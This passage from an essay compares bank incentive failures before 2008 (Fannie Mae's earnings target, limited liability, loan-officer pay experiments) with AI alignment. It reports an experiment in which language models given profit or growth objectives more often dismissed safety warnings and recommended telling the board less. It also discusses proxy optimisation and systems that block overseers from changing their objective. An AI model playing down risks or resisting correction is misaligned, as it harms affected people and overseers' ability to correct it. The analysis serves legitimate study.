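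Courts have mostly followed the second half of that decision. Under the business judgment rule, they will not second-guess directors who informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest. *The Myth of Maximizing Shareholder Value* (Stout, 2016) concludes that managers of public companies therefore have no enforceable duty to maximise shareholder value, and may look after employees, customers or the company itself. Stout allows one exception, for directors who decide to sell a public company to a private owner.

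Other lawyers find this absurd. Miller (2023) argues in *Delaware Law Requires Directors to Manage the Corporation* that the supreme court of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, settled long ago that directors must manage for the benefit of shareholders. The two positions are closer than they look, because a duty can exist even though courts rarely enforce it. Enforcement is difficult because directors can defend almost any decision as good for shareholders in the long run.

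The U.S. Supreme Court (2014) rejected the idea that a company's purpose is "simply to make money" in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby*, saying it "flies in the face of modern corporate law". But the case was about whether a family-owned chain of craft shops could refuse on religious grounds to pay for some kinds of contraception, so the remark tells us little about the duties of a bank with thousands of shareholders. *Corporate Power Is Corporate Purpose II* quotes two scholars who read the law as giving companies broad discretion to temper profit with other values. It also says that Delaware law gives only stockholders enforceable rights. Employees and borrowers cannot vote out directors whose decisions they dislike.

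In 2005, the law left a mortgage lender's managers to decide what "profit" meant in practice. Directors could have refused to make risky loans on the grounds that caution would be more profitable in the long run. They could also approve the loans and rely on the same rule when the losses came. Citigroup's shareholders sued its directors for failing to monitor its subprime risks, but in 2009 a Delaware court dismissed most of the claims, holding that directors are not liable for failing to predict a business risk. So the pressure on banks to pursue profit came mainly from shareholders' votes, the threat of takeover and executives' pay.

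### From a broad aim to a number

Managers cannot check within a week whether a loan officer has maximised the bank's long-run value, so they set proxies as targets. Common ones in banking were return on equity, market share and earnings per share, and managers can do well on each of these without making the bank more valuable.

Return on equity is profit divided by the owners' capital. It equals return on assets multiplied by leverage:

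profit / capital = (profit / assets) × (assets / capital)

A bank that earns 1% on its assets has a return on equity of 10% if its assets are 10 times its equity, and 25% if they are 25 times its equity. Its managers can therefore reach a target of 25% by finding much better loans or by borrowing more, and borrowing more is easier. In the years before the crisis, Deutsche Bank set a target of 25% for its pre-tax return on equity.

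Market share has a different weakness as a goal. Countrywide wanted 30% of the American mortgage market, and a lender with that target has to match its rivals' terms even when it thinks the terms are foolish.

Earnings per share is profit divided by the number of shares, so a company can raise it by buying back its own shares, even if it earns less profit than it otherwise would. Fannie Mae's finance chief, Timothy Howard, gave the board an example in November 1996. He forecast that net income would grow by 9.8% a year over four years, and earnings per share by 11.8%. Interest on the money borrowed for buybacks would slow profit growth by about one percentage point, but the smaller number of shares would more than offset the effect on earnings per share. Buybacks are a normal way to return money to shareholders, and this one may well have been good for them.

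### Fannie Mae's $6.46

This example comes from the *Report of the Special Examination of Fannie Mae* (2006) by the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), which then regulated Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The report covers an accounting scandal between 1998 and mid-2004, before the mortgage crisis, and the misreporting did not cause the losses of 2008. The example is useful because the documents clearly show how hitting a number can become an organisation's overriding goal.

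Franklin Raines became chief executive of Fannie Mae in 1999 and set a goal of doubling earnings per share in five years, from $3.23 in 1998 to $6.46 in 2003. Employees throughout the company received stock options that depended on reaching it. In 2000 the head of internal audit prepared a speech to his staff, whose job included checking the company's accounts. He wrote that they "must live, breathe and dream $6.46" and that "we all have a lot of money riding on it".

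Annual bonuses also depended on earnings per share. They reached their maximum at a figure set for each year, and reported earnings per share came remarkably close to that figure.

| Year | Earnings per share needed for the maximum bonus | Reported earnings per share, compared with that figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | $3.23 | 0.1 cents above |
| 1999 | $3.69 | 3.0 cents above |
| 2000 | $4.27 | 1.3 cents above |
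| 2001 | $4.93 | 27.0 cents above |
| 2002 | $6.29 | 2.6 cents above |
| 2003 | $7.32 | 2.9 cents below |

Fannie Mae came within three cents of the figure in each of these years except 2001, when short-term interest rates fell by more than four percentage points and produced a windfall. OFHEO concluded that senior managers had deliberately achieved this by breaking accounting rules, moving income between years and timing repurchases of debt, in order to increase their own pay. It estimated that the company had overstated its income and capital by $10.6 billion. Raines received more than $90 million from 1998 to 2003, of which over $52 million depended directly on earnings per share. In OFHEO's press release, *Fannie Mae Façade* (2006), the agency's acting director accused executives of managing earnings "to the one-hundredth of a penny". Fannie Mae agreed to a $400 million settlement, which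 OFHEO (2006) announced the same day. Raines denied wrongdoing, and in 2012 a federal judge threw out shareholders' fraud claims against him for lack of evidence that he had meant to deceive them.

We would not expect a profit-maximiser to produce the pattern in the table. Bonuses stopped growing once earnings reached the maximum-payout figure, so in a good year the executives gained nothing from further profit and had a reason to defer it to later years. In a 1992 self-evaluation, Howard noted that profits were nearly $100 million above plan, which he thought was almost too much. He also noted that the company had moved more than $12 million of after-tax income into the next two years by buying back expensive debt.

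In 2000 the company's controller expected share buybacks to add 19 cents to earnings per share by 2003. Almost five of those cents came from assuming a lower share price, because the same money would then buy more shares. Buybacks therefore meant that a fall in the share price made it easier to reach a target meant to reward executives for enriching shareholders.

By the unity test, this looks like the insider model. Against this, investors liked smooth earnings, and anyone who sold before the scandal may have done well out of them, so Stout's point about different kinds of shareholder applies. But the shareholders who stayed lost tens of billions of dollars in market value.

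Both sides of the debate about corporate purpose can cite this case. Stout's supporters can point out that pursuing a measure of shareholder value hurt shareholders. Jensen's can reply that Fannie Mae had a public mission as well as private owners, which made it hard to hold the company to either purpose, and that according to OFHEO its managers encouraged people to think that whatever was good for the company was good for housing. The case is also a problem for Friedman's doctrine, because he assumed that companies would follow rules written by others. In a 2004 memorandum, the chief operating officer, Daniel Mudd, recalled that Fannie Mae used to "be able to write, or have written, rules that worked for us".

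### What happens to whatever the measure leaves out

The $6.46 target did not include sound accounting or risk management, and OFHEO found that both suffered. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that it is routinely impossible to specify an AI's reward perfectly, just as it is to write a complete contract in business. Because targets usually leave something out, the important question is how much harm the omission does.

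*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this mathematically. In its model, a person cares about several features of the world and wants more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one means less of another. The person gives a machine a proxy that depends on only some of the features, and the machine raises the proxy as far as it can.

In a simple model, a lending team divides 40 staff hours between making loans, v, and checking them, c. The true value of its work is √v + √c, so the first hour of either activity is worth much more than the fortieth. The best possible result comes from an even split, which gives √20 + √20 = 8.94. If the bank rewards only loan volume, the team spends all 40 hours making loans, and the value falls to √40 = 6.32, which is 29% less.

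Their first theorem generalises this. If the machine's optimisation settles at a final state, every feature the proxy leaves out ends up at its lowest possible level. This is because, as long as an omitted feature is above its minimum, the machine can reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase one that the proxy includes, so it has not finished optimising.

The damage can be limited. In the example, checking cannot fall below zero hours, so the value cannot fall below 6.32. The second theorem gives two conditions under which the damage has no such limit. First, for every level of value u, the set of states that are both feasible and worth at least u must be compact, which roughly means that the world cannot move forever in any direction without becoming either impossible or worse than u. Second, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions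 hold, then for any u, however low, maximising a fixed proxy that omits such a feature will eventually push the value to the person below u, whatever method the machine uses.

The first condition plausibly holds for a bank, since most good things have diminishing returns and rising costs. Whether the second holds depends on what the target omits. Hours of checking cannot fall below zero, but a bank's losses can keep growing until they have used up its capital and then fall on its lenders and on other firms. The result also depends on the machine optimising until no further gain is possible, whereas people in banks get tired, have scruples or go home. Finally, the omitted feature has to compete with the measured one for resources. Rewarding volume would not eliminate careful checking if checking brought in more customers, but during the boom it probably drove them away.

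The proxy can also be useful for a while. Suppose the team starts with 2 hours on loans and 38 on checking, so the value is about 7.58. Another hour of lending adds about 0.32, and losing an hour of checking takes away about 0.08. Rewarding volume is therefore the right policy at first, and the value rises until the hours are equal. It then falls, but does not drop below its original level until lending takes more than 38 hours. Someone who compared only the results before and after might judge the target a success long after it had begun to do harm.

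Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to make the machine leave the omitted features as they are, which works in theory but is difficult when nobody has a full list of them. The other is to keep changing the proxy. The person rewards whatever is most valuable at the moment, watches what happens, and switches before the gains run out. This works only if the machine does not waste resources, change the world faster than the person can react, or interfere with the person's ability to change the proxy.

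Fannie Mae failed the last condition. While OFHEO was examining its accounts, senior managers had the company's lobbyists seek a law that would reduce the agency's funding until its director was replaced. This closely resembles what AI researchers fear from a system that protects its objective, although here particular people with large bonuses made the decision.

### Why shareholders can gain from a bad gamble

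Even if we solved the measurement problem and gave managers the exact value of the shares as their objective, a heavily indebted bank might still take gambles that destroy value, because its shareholders have limited liability. They keep whatever remains after the bank pays its debts, but if it cannot pay, they lose only their investment. If the bank ends up with assets worth V and owes D, shareholders receive V − D or zero, whichever is greater.

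Suppose a bank owes 95. A safe plan will leave it with 102. A gamble will leave it with 120 or 70, with equal probability.

| | Bank's assets | Lenders receive | Shareholders receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | 102 | 95 | 7 |
| Gamble succeeds | 120 | 95 | 25 |
| Gamble fails | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Gamble, on average | 95 | 82.5 | 12.5 |

The gamble costs the bank 7 on average, but it raises the shareholders' expected payoff from 7 to 12.5 because the lenders bear most of the loss when it fails. Jensen and Meckling described this incentive in 1976. In a later paper, Jensen recommended maximising the total market value of the firm, which includes the lenders' claims. A manager who followed that rule would choose the safe plan, while one who maximised the value of the shares would choose the gamble.

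Whether shareholders prefer the gamble depends on the bank's debt, D. For debts between 70 and 102, the safe plan gives them 102 − D and the gamble gives them, on average, half of (120 − D). The gamble is better for them only if D is greater than 84. A bank with more capital and less debt would prefer the safe plan, which is an argument for Greenspan's later proposal that regulators should demand more capital.

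Lenders who understood this would charge more interest or refuse to lend. Depositors with government insurance have little reason to do either, and other lenders have less reason to if they expect a bailout.

Two other considerations could restrain the shareholders. The gamble gains them 5.5 but ruins the bank half the time, so if a surviving bank would earn them more than 11 in future profits, the expected loss outweighs the gain. Many shareholders also own funds that hold hundreds of companies. If the bank's collapse would reduce the value of their other investments by more than 11, they too should prefer the safe plan. *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (2014), by the legal scholars John Armour and Jeffrey Gordon, makes the second argument about large banks. In a financial crisis, diversified shareholders also lose money on their other investments, so a bank that maximises its own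 share price may be acting against the interests of most of its shareholders.

American law does not require directors to consider how their company's conduct affects its stockholders' other investments. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a Meta shareholder argued that the company's directors owed a duty to stockholders as diversified investors, and should therefore consider the harm its social networks did to the wider economy. The Delaware judge dismissed the claim (Laster, 2024). He held that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that particular company, a point so basic that earlier decisions had left it unstated. He accepted that a company can profit by pushing costs onto others, but thought the case for changing directors' duties was far from clear, and noted that companies could adopt the broader duty in their own charters.

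All this weakens the survival test, but a deliberate gamble can explain a bank's failure only if somebody at the bank knew the odds. That explanation fits a lender that knew its loans were poor and borrowed heavily to make more of them, but it doesn't fit Citigroup's super-senior slices, which the bank thought were almost riskless and which offered too small a gain to make a gamble attractive.

### Evidence from comparing banks

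Several groups of economists have in effect run the dose test, by comparing banks with closer and looser ties to their shareholders' interests.

Luc Laeven and Ross Levine studied more than 250 banks in 48 countries in *Bank Governance, Regulation and Risk Taking* (2009), using pre-crisis data. They measured risk with a z-score, which is a bank's return on assets plus its ratio of capital to assets, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. A bank with a return of 1%, capital of 8% and a standard deviation of 0.9% has a z-score of 10, so its return would have to fall ten standard deviations below average to wipe out its capital. Banks with large, powerful owners had lower scores, so they were closer to failure, as limited liability would lead us to expect. Managers usually have their jobs and much of their wealth tied to one bank, so without a strong owner they tend to be more cautious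 than shareholders would like.

*The Credit Crisis Around the Globe* (2012), by Andrea Beltratti and René Stulz, compared the share returns of large banks across the world during the crisis, from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks whose boards scored better on standard measures of shareholder-friendliness had lower returns. This counts against the common view that the banks that got into trouble were badly governed, with boards that neglected their shareholders.

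It is weaker evidence that shareholder-friendly boards caused the losses. Such boards may have chosen strategies that investors wanted in 2006 and that later turned out badly. David Erkens, Mingyi Hung and Pedro Matos, in *Corporate Governance in the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis* (2012), studied 296 financial firms in 30 countries and found that those with more independent directors and more institutional shareholders had worse returns. The institutional shareholders seem to have encouraged risk before the crisis. The firms with more independent directors did worse because they raised more new capital during the crisis. Selling shares at a low price hurts existing shareholders but protects lenders, so on this reading the independent boards were being prudent at their shareholders' expense.

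There is also contrary evidence from individual bankers' shareholdings. Allen Berger, Björn Imbierowicz and Christian Rauch compared 85 American commercial banks that failed with 256 that did not, in *The Roles of Corporate Governance in Bank Failures During the Recent Financial Crisis* (2016). Failure was more likely where lower-level managers owned more of the shares, but the chief executive's shareholding made no clear difference. If chief executives passed a devotion to shareholder value down to their staff, we would expect the chief executive's stake to matter most. Fahlenbrach and Stulz likewise found no sign that banks did better when their chief executives had more at stake in the share price.

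I think the dose test gives the shareholder model moderate support on risk-taking, mainly from Laeven and Levine, but rather little on the crisis losses. The researchers could not assign boards or owners to banks at random. Their findings do cast doubt on one popular remedy, giving shareholders more control over a heavily indebted bank. This would reduce the agency problem between owners and managers, but it might make the bank more dangerous to everyone else.

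### A profit objective in AI systems

Researchers cannot give the same bank two different objectives and compare the results, but they can do this with a language model. *The Profit Alignment Problem*, cited earlier, reports the most direct experiment of this kind. Eight models played a financial assistant at a fictional cleaning products manufacturer. In each trial, a model received one document with a possible warning sign and a reassuring comment from a company expert. In one document, workplace injuries had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, and the safety coordinator noted that the total was still below the threshold for notifying the board.

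The instructions came in three versions. The baseline stated no objective. The second told the model to maximise profitability and to judge correctly which issues mattered, without escalating routine ones or missing serious ones. The third added the costs of both kinds of mistake. Each of eight models ran 50 times on every combination of three documents and three versions, for a total of 3,600 trials. Three models, including one of the eight tested, graded the answers.

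Under the second version, the share of answers that accepted the reassurance and dismissed the risk rose 6.8 percentage points, and the share that recommended telling the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. Spelling out the costs on both sides reduced these effects only a little. Dismissals still rose 5.4 points over the baseline, and recommendations to tell the board fell to 66.0%.

The models acknowledged the risk in more than 99% of their written reasoning, with or without the profit instruction, but the instruction changed how they used arguments about money. At baseline, they used profitability as a reason to escalate in 56.0% of their reasoning, for example because an accident would cost more than an investigation. With the profit objective, this fell to 46.1%, while the share using profitability to dismiss the risk rose from 24.2% to 36.1%. A profit-maximiser could argue either way, so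 the shift is harder to explain as simply good judgement about profit.

The size of the shift also varied widely between models. OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini shifted by more than 15 points and DeepSeek R1 by 12, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3 hardly shifted. In a small follow-up, o4-mini's shift dropped from about 20 points to 3 when it had to reason at greater length. All eight models date from 2025, so current ones may behave differently. Still, the variation shows that a profit objective does not force a capable system to play down risks.

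A second study tested whether better wording would help, using 3,240 trials on four of the models. It removed the warning against escalating too much, so that the objective was the only difference.

| Objective given to the models | Change in risk-dismissing answers, in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise efficiency | +9.7 | 0.003 |
| Maximise growth | +9.7 | 0.003 |
| Maximise profit | +8.3 | 0.011 |
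| Sound business judgement | +7.2 | 0.027 |
| Stakeholder aligned | +6.4 | 0.051 |
| Profit plus safety | +6.4 | 0.051 |
| Reasonable diligence | +6.1 | 0.062 |
| Safety only | +0.6 | 0.93 |

Adding safety to profit, or telling the model to consider all stakeholders, produced nearly as large a shift as profit alone. Each of these two results is borderline on its own, since a p-value of 0.051 means that chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in twenty. Still, there is no sign that the broader objectives prevented the shift. Profit does not seem to be special either, because growth and efficiency had slightly larger effects.

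*The Profit Alignment Problem* treats the models' lack of response to the safety-only objective as evidence of misalignment, because models that simply followed their objective would have responded to it too. Another explanation is that the models already treated safety as important, so naming it as the objective changed nothing. The experiment also used deliberately ambiguous warning signs, some of which a competent reviewer could have dismissed. When the danger was obvious, every model escalated it whatever its objective. The experiment therefore shows a bias in close cases, which is still serious in mortgage lending, where a bank makes thousands of close decisions.

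Companies have tried changing the wording too. In 2019 the Business Roundtable, a group of chief executives of large American companies, issued a public statement rejecting shareholder primacy, though Meaghe (2020) doubted that businesses were acting on it. For *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked the companies whose chief executives had signed the statement whether the board had approved it. Of the 48 that replied, only one said yes, which they took as a sign that the companies expected no real change. Their main argument is that promising to serve other people gave executives no new reason to do so, because executives' pay still depended on the share price and only shareholders could vote. The promise might even protect bad managers, who could excuse poor results by saying they had been helping some other group.

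The banks' behavior resembles the "stakeholder aligned" result, but the causes are probably different. The models had no bonuses to protect or shareholders to please. They seem to have picked up from their training an idea of how people in business treat an inconvenient warning, and even mild business language was enough to make them act on it.

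## How pay passed the goal to executives, traders and loan officers

A bank's board may want to maximise shareholder value, but a loan officer in a branch mostly goes by a pay formula. If the shareholder model is right, pay should pass the owners' objective down through the firm largely unchanged. Under the insider model, people at each level follow their own pay formula, even where this costs the shareholders money.

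### What earned money at each level

| | What earned the money | When it arrived | Could anyone take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Annual profit and the share price | Cash every year, plus shares and options that became saleable over several years | Seldom the cash, though unsold shares fell with the firm |
| Trader | The year's revenue or trading profit | Mostly soon after the year ended | Almost never |
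| Loan officer | The number and size of loans | Soon after the loans closed | Seldom |
| Outside broker | Each completed loan, with more for a higher interest rate | When the borrower signed | Only by pursuing a small firm with few assets |

Chief executives had the most to lose. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2009), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, examined the pay of 95 chief executives at large American banks and other lenders. The executives' pay in 2006 averaged $7.9 million, of which less than a tenth was salary. They also held shares and options in their own banks worth $88 million on average, more than ten times a year's pay.

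Traders had much less at stake in the bank's future. UBS told its shareholders in 2008 that it had based bonuses on revenue after staff costs, without formally considering whether the earnings would last. Its traders could also borrow from the bank cheaply, so a super-senior slice that paid slightly more than the bank's own borrowing cost added to their revenue every year until it failed. Thomas Maheras, who helped run Citigroup's investment bank, earned more than $34 million in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Citigroup's rules allowed it to reclaim pay in a few narrow circumstances, but the commission found that it never did, despite its losses.

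The Senate inquiry found that Washington Mutual paid its loan officers mainly for volume, and paid them more for riskier types of loan. Outside brokers could also earn more by raising a borrower's interest rate. If a borrower qualified for a $300,000 mortgage at 6.5% but the broker persuaded her to sign at 7%, the lender might pay the broker an extra $3,000, because investors would pay more for the loan. The higher rate also made default more likely, but the broker didn't bear that loss. The lender kept some of the risk, because investors could often make it buy back loans that defaulted within the first few months. Such buyback demands helped bankrupt New Century in 2007.

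### A loan that fails in the third year

Suppose a trader makes a loan that lets the bank record a profit of $3 million this year. The loan has a one-in-five chance of failing in its third year and costing the bank $20 million. On average, the bank loses $1 million, since 3 − 0.2 × 20 = −1. The trader's bonus is 10% of the recorded profit, or $300,000.

| | Loan is good (80%) | Loan fails (20%) | Average |
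|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's result before bonuses | $3 million | −$17 million | −$1 million |
| Trader, if the bonus arrives this year | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Trader, if the bank holds the bonus for three years and cancels it when the loan fails | $300,000 | $0 | $240,000 |
| Trader, if he also bears 10% of the loss | $300,000 | −$1.7 million | −$100,000 |

The trader gains from a loan that the bank should refuse. He doesn't have to be dishonest or even know the odds, since he will do well by copying whatever earned the biggest bonuses last year.

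Delaying the bonus for three years lowers his average gain by only a fifth, so he still benefits from making the loan. The delay gives him a reason to choose the safer of two loans with the same initial profit. To remove his incentive to make the bad loan, the bank would have to charge him when it failed, and few employees could pay $1.7 million. Employees therefore have the same one-sided bet that limited liability gives shareholders. The partners who owned Wall Street's investment banks before the firms went public did bear such losses.

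### Chief executives who kept their shares

Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no sign that banks came through the crisis better when their chief executives had more of their own money in the shares. Those banks should have done better if bad pay caused the crisis. The study compared share returns from July 2007 to December 2008, allowing for factors such as each bank's size and past performance. Where the chief executive's stake was one standard deviation larger in dollars, the bank's share return was about 10 percentage points lower, and its return on equity was lower by a similar amount.

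This result is weaker than it sounds, because the link with share returns was not statistically significant when the stake was measured as a percentage of the company's shares. Returns also did not differ significantly between the quarter of banks with the largest stakes and the quarter with the smallest. Overall, the evidence suggests that banks with larger stakes did no better, and perhaps worse. Stock options, which many people blamed for encouraging risk, showed no harmful effect.

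The chief executives did not sell off their shares before the crash. On average they sold less than 2% of their holdings in most quarters of 2007 and 2008, and more than 75% of them reported no sales. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also looked for contracts that would have protected the chief executives against a falling share price, and found none. The average chief executive lost $31 million on shares, although the median loss was $5 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that the executives took risks they believed would benefit shareholders.

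Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers and James Cayne of Bear Stearns are the best-known examples of executives who lost fortunes in the crisis. Each had a stake in his firm worth roughly $1 billion at the end of 2006 and lost most or all of it. But *The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) estimates that between 2000 and 2008 the top five executives took out about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and $1 billion at Lehman through cash bonuses and share sales.

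| Top five executives, 2000–2008, in January 2009 dollars | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | $327 million | $164 million |
| Net proceeds from selling shares and options | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Value of what they still held after the collapse | $29 million | $0 |
| Total | $1,462 million | $1,014 million |
| Value of their holdings at the start of 2000 | $798 million | $601 million |
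| Gain over the period, excluding salaries | $664 million | $413 million |

Neither firm reclaimed any of the bonuses. Lehman's compensation committee awarded 2007 bonuses partly for "successfully navigating the difficult credit and mortgage market environments".

These findings are compatible because the studies start from different dates. Fahlenbrach and Stulz start at the end of 2006, close to the peak in share prices, so they mostly record losses. Bebchuk and colleagues start in 2000 and include the years when both firms' share prices quadrupled. Fuld lost about $930 million measured from the peak, but he took out $523 million over the whole period, against initial holdings of $301 million. Cayne took out $388 million against initial holdings of $360 million, so by this measure he slightly more than broke even.

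The two groups also answer different questions. An executive who kept his shares in 2007 presumably did not expect his firm to collapse in 2008. But in 2004 he may still have chosen a strategy with a small chance of eventual ruin because it would raise that year's bonus. Bebchuk and colleagues show that executives had an incentive to do this. They acknowledge that they have not shown that anyone acted on it, and that executives who saw no danger would have behaved the same way without the incentive.

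Risk can also cause high pay. Most people dislike having their wealth tied up in a volatile company, so a manager who has to hold its shares will ask for more pay. Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman (2015) tested this idea in *Yesterday's Heroes*. They measured each financial firm's risk by how volatile its shares had been many years earlier, which current pay could not have caused. The riskier firms paid more and were also more likely to have institutional investors as shareholders, the owners best able to object if they disliked the pay. So the poor performance of high-paying firms in the crisis is not good evidence that pay made them reckless.

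On the dose test, the evidence about chief executives fits the shareholder model slightly better than the insider model. Closer financial ties between chief executives and shareholders did not make banks safer, and may have made them do worse. However, returns in a crash are a poor measure of how much risk an executive meant to take, because they also depend on luck.

### Experiments on loan officers

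There is much better evidence that pay changes what employees lower in the firm do. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) studies a trial that a large American commercial bank ran in New England in 2005. The loans went to small businesses, not home buyers, but the pay scheme was common across banking.

The bank's managers had seen competitors pay for performance and wanted their own loan officers to find new customers. They cut the fixed salaries of about half the officers by 20% and added a bonus. Half of the bonus score depended on the dollar amount lent, a quarter on the number of loans, and a quarter on how quickly the officer decided. Officers lost the bonus if reviewers found fault with more than 5% of the loans they had approved. The other officers kept their fixed salaries.

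An old merger had left the bank with two personnel computer systems, and the new scheme covered only the officers on one of them. Officers were not assigned to the systems at random, but the two groups had handled similar applications and made similar decisions the year before, so Agarwal and Ben-David could compare how each group changed. Their data covered more than 30,000 applications and over 130 officers.

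Officers on the bonus scheme made 31% more loans, and their loans were 15% larger. They approved more of the applications they already had, but did not bring in significantly more applications or better ones, which the managers had hoped for. They lent more than the customer had asked for in 17% of cases, compared with about 3.5% for the other officers.

The extra loans looked as sound as the rest on paper, with similar credit scores and interest rates. But the share that fell at least 90 days behind within a year was 1.2 percentage points higher than the 4.3% for officers on fixed pay. The likely reason is that officers stopped acting on what they learned from meeting the borrower. Credit scores counted for nearly twice as much in their approvals as in those of the other officers, while their own risk ratings hardly counted at all. This also explains why the quality review did not protect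 the bank, since a reviewer could see the credit score but not the bad impression a borrower made.

The higher default rate does not by itself prove that the extra loans lost money. But the bank's risk managers thought the rate was too high, and early in 2006 the bank put everyone back on fixed salaries. The bank kept all of these loans, so it bore the losses itself. A mortgage lender that had sold its loans would have had less reason to check how they performed or to change how it paid its staff.

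Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015) had more control over the conditions in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*. They recruited about 200 experienced loan officers from Indian banks and gave them real small-business loan applications. The banks had already processed these, so the researchers knew which loans had gone bad. The officers made more than 14,000 decisions under randomly assigned pay schemes, including these three:

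| Payment in rupees | Approves a loan that performs | Approves a loan that defaults | Rejects the application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak incentive | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Payment for volume | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Strong incentive | 50 | −100 | 0 |

Someone who cared only about money would approve every application under the volume scheme. Under the weak incentive, they would approve a loan only if its chance of performing was above one half, and under the strong incentive only if it was above two thirds.

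The officers responded as this predicts. Payment for volume led them to approve more loans of lower quality. The strong incentive made them examine applications more carefully and lend more profitably. The benefit shrank when the researchers delayed payment by three months or limited what an officer could lose. So performance pay can improve lending if it is tied to the right thing. Behr, Drexler and colleagues also report in *Financial Incentives and Loan Officer Behavior* that officers whose pay scheme punished bad loans worked harder to find new customers when their bonuses were at risk.

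In both experiments, employees followed their pay formula, and at the New England bank this led them to act against what the managers wanted. On the unity test, that is good evidence for the insider model. But a bank may choose a crude formula knowingly. In a model by Heider and Inderst (2012), stronger competition makes finding borrowers more important, and a bank may respond by paying its loan officers steep bonuses for loan volume. The bank then lends too much, as we would expect from a profit-maximiser that faces rivals and has difficulty motivating its staff.

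### Whether bankers believed in what they sold

The main alternative to the pay explanation is that bankers were wrong about house prices. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested this in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* by looking at how bankers spent their own money. They used public records to trace the homes of 400 mid-level securitisation managers, and compared these managers with lawyers outside real estate and with stock analysts who covered industries other than housebuilding.

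During the boom, the securitisation managers were more likely than the other groups to buy second homes or move to more expensive ones, and they did worse on their homes overall. If they had known that a crash was coming, they should have sold their homes or at least avoided buying more. Large bonuses may explain some of the purchases, and people also buy homes to live in. Still, it is hard to believe that managers who bought homes this way knew a housing crash would soon destroy the securities they were selling.

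Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012) make a broader case for mistaken belief in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* They cite a forecast that Lehman analysts published in August 2005 for a pool of subprime mortgages. If house prices fell by 5% a year for three years, the analysts expected the pool to lose about 17% of its value, which would have been disastrous for many of the securities built on such pools. They called this scenario "meltdown" and gave it a probability of 5%. The analysts understood what falling prices would do but thought such a fall unlikely. Foote and colleagues also note that insiders bore some of the largest losses, which we would not expect if they had been deceiving outsiders.

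I find this convincing about house prices, but it explains less about individual loans. A loan officer could sincerely believe that prices would keep rising and also know that a particular borrower could not afford the payments. Rising prices would make the borrower's inability to pay seem unimportant, since the borrower could refinance or sell. Mistaken belief explains why banks kept super-senior slices that offered little extra return, but not why officers in New England began to overlook bad impressions of their customers when their pay changed, while colleagues at the same bank did not.

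Pay can also affect belief, because people find it easier to think well of a loan when they earn money by approving it. In the Indian experiment, officers under generous schemes rated the same applications as less risky. Promotion can add to this optimism, since a firm that promotes its best earners during a boom will promote optimists.

Mistaken belief therefore explains well the behavior of chief executives and the managers of mortgage securities, who lost money alongside their firms, while pay formulas better explain the behavior of loan officers and brokers. On the unity test, this is a problem for the shareholder model, because people in the same firm were acting for different reasons. On the dose test, top executives with larger stakes in their bank did not produce better results, but paying lower-level staff a bonus for volume clearly increased volume.

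### Pay rules since 2008

In 2009 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the large economies, set standards under which banks should withhold 40% to 60% of senior staff's variable pay for at least three years and be able to reduce it if results turned out badly. The European Union wrote similar rules into law and later lengthened the delay to four or five years. Since 2015, Britain has also required banks to be able to reclaim bonuses (known as clawback) for at least seven years after awarding them.

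Lehman and Bear Stearns already made executives hold most share awards for five years before selling. As Bebchuk and colleagues point out, this did little to make long-serving executives think further ahead, because each year another five-year-old award became available to sell. Between 2000 and 2007, the top executives whose holdings are known sold 8.1 million Bear Stearns shares and 23.5 million Lehman shares, more than they still held in 2008. They therefore had good reason each year to care about that year's share price. The newer rules are stricter because a bank can cancel withheld pay after bad results, and in Britain can also reclaim pay it has already handed over.

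In 2014 the European Union capped bankers' bonuses at 100% of fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders agreed. Banks responded by raising fixed pay. Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2018), in *Effectiveness and (In)Efficiencies of Compensation Regulation*, found no evidence that the banks most affected became safer, and several signs that they became riskier. An executive with a higher guaranteed salary has less to lose from a bad year, and a bank in trouble finds it harder to cut salaries than bonuses.

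There is less evidence on deferral and clawback, partly because banks rarely have to use them on a large scale. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022), a theoretical study, shows that a moderate mandatory delay in pay can make managers take more care over risk but a very long one backfires. In the best-known American case, Wells Fargo cancelled or reclaimed more than $130 million of two executives' pay after staff under pressure from sales targets had opened millions of accounts that customers had apparently not asked for. That was a response to misconduct, and banks find it much harder to reclaim pay from someone who made an honest bet that every colleague approved of.

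The rules now differ between countries. The European Union kept its bonus cap in the banking directive that took effect in January 2026. Britain abolished its cap in October 2023, and two years later roughly halved the minimum delay for senior managers' bonuses, to four years. In the United States, a 2010 law required regulators to restrict pay that encourages excessive risk at financial firms. They proposed rules in 2011, 2016 and 2024, but had adopted none by the start of 2026.

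Two narrower American rules are in force. The first requires listed companies to reclaim executives' bonuses if they have to correct the accounts on which the bonuses were based, even if the executives did nothing wrong. It would not apply to a bank that reported its profits correctly and then lost everything. The second, in force since 2011, bars lenders from paying a loan officer or broker more for persuading a borrower to accept a higher interest rate. Lenders may still base pay on the amount lent, so a scheme much like the one in New England would still be legal for mortgages.

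### Whether reward produces an agent that seeks reward

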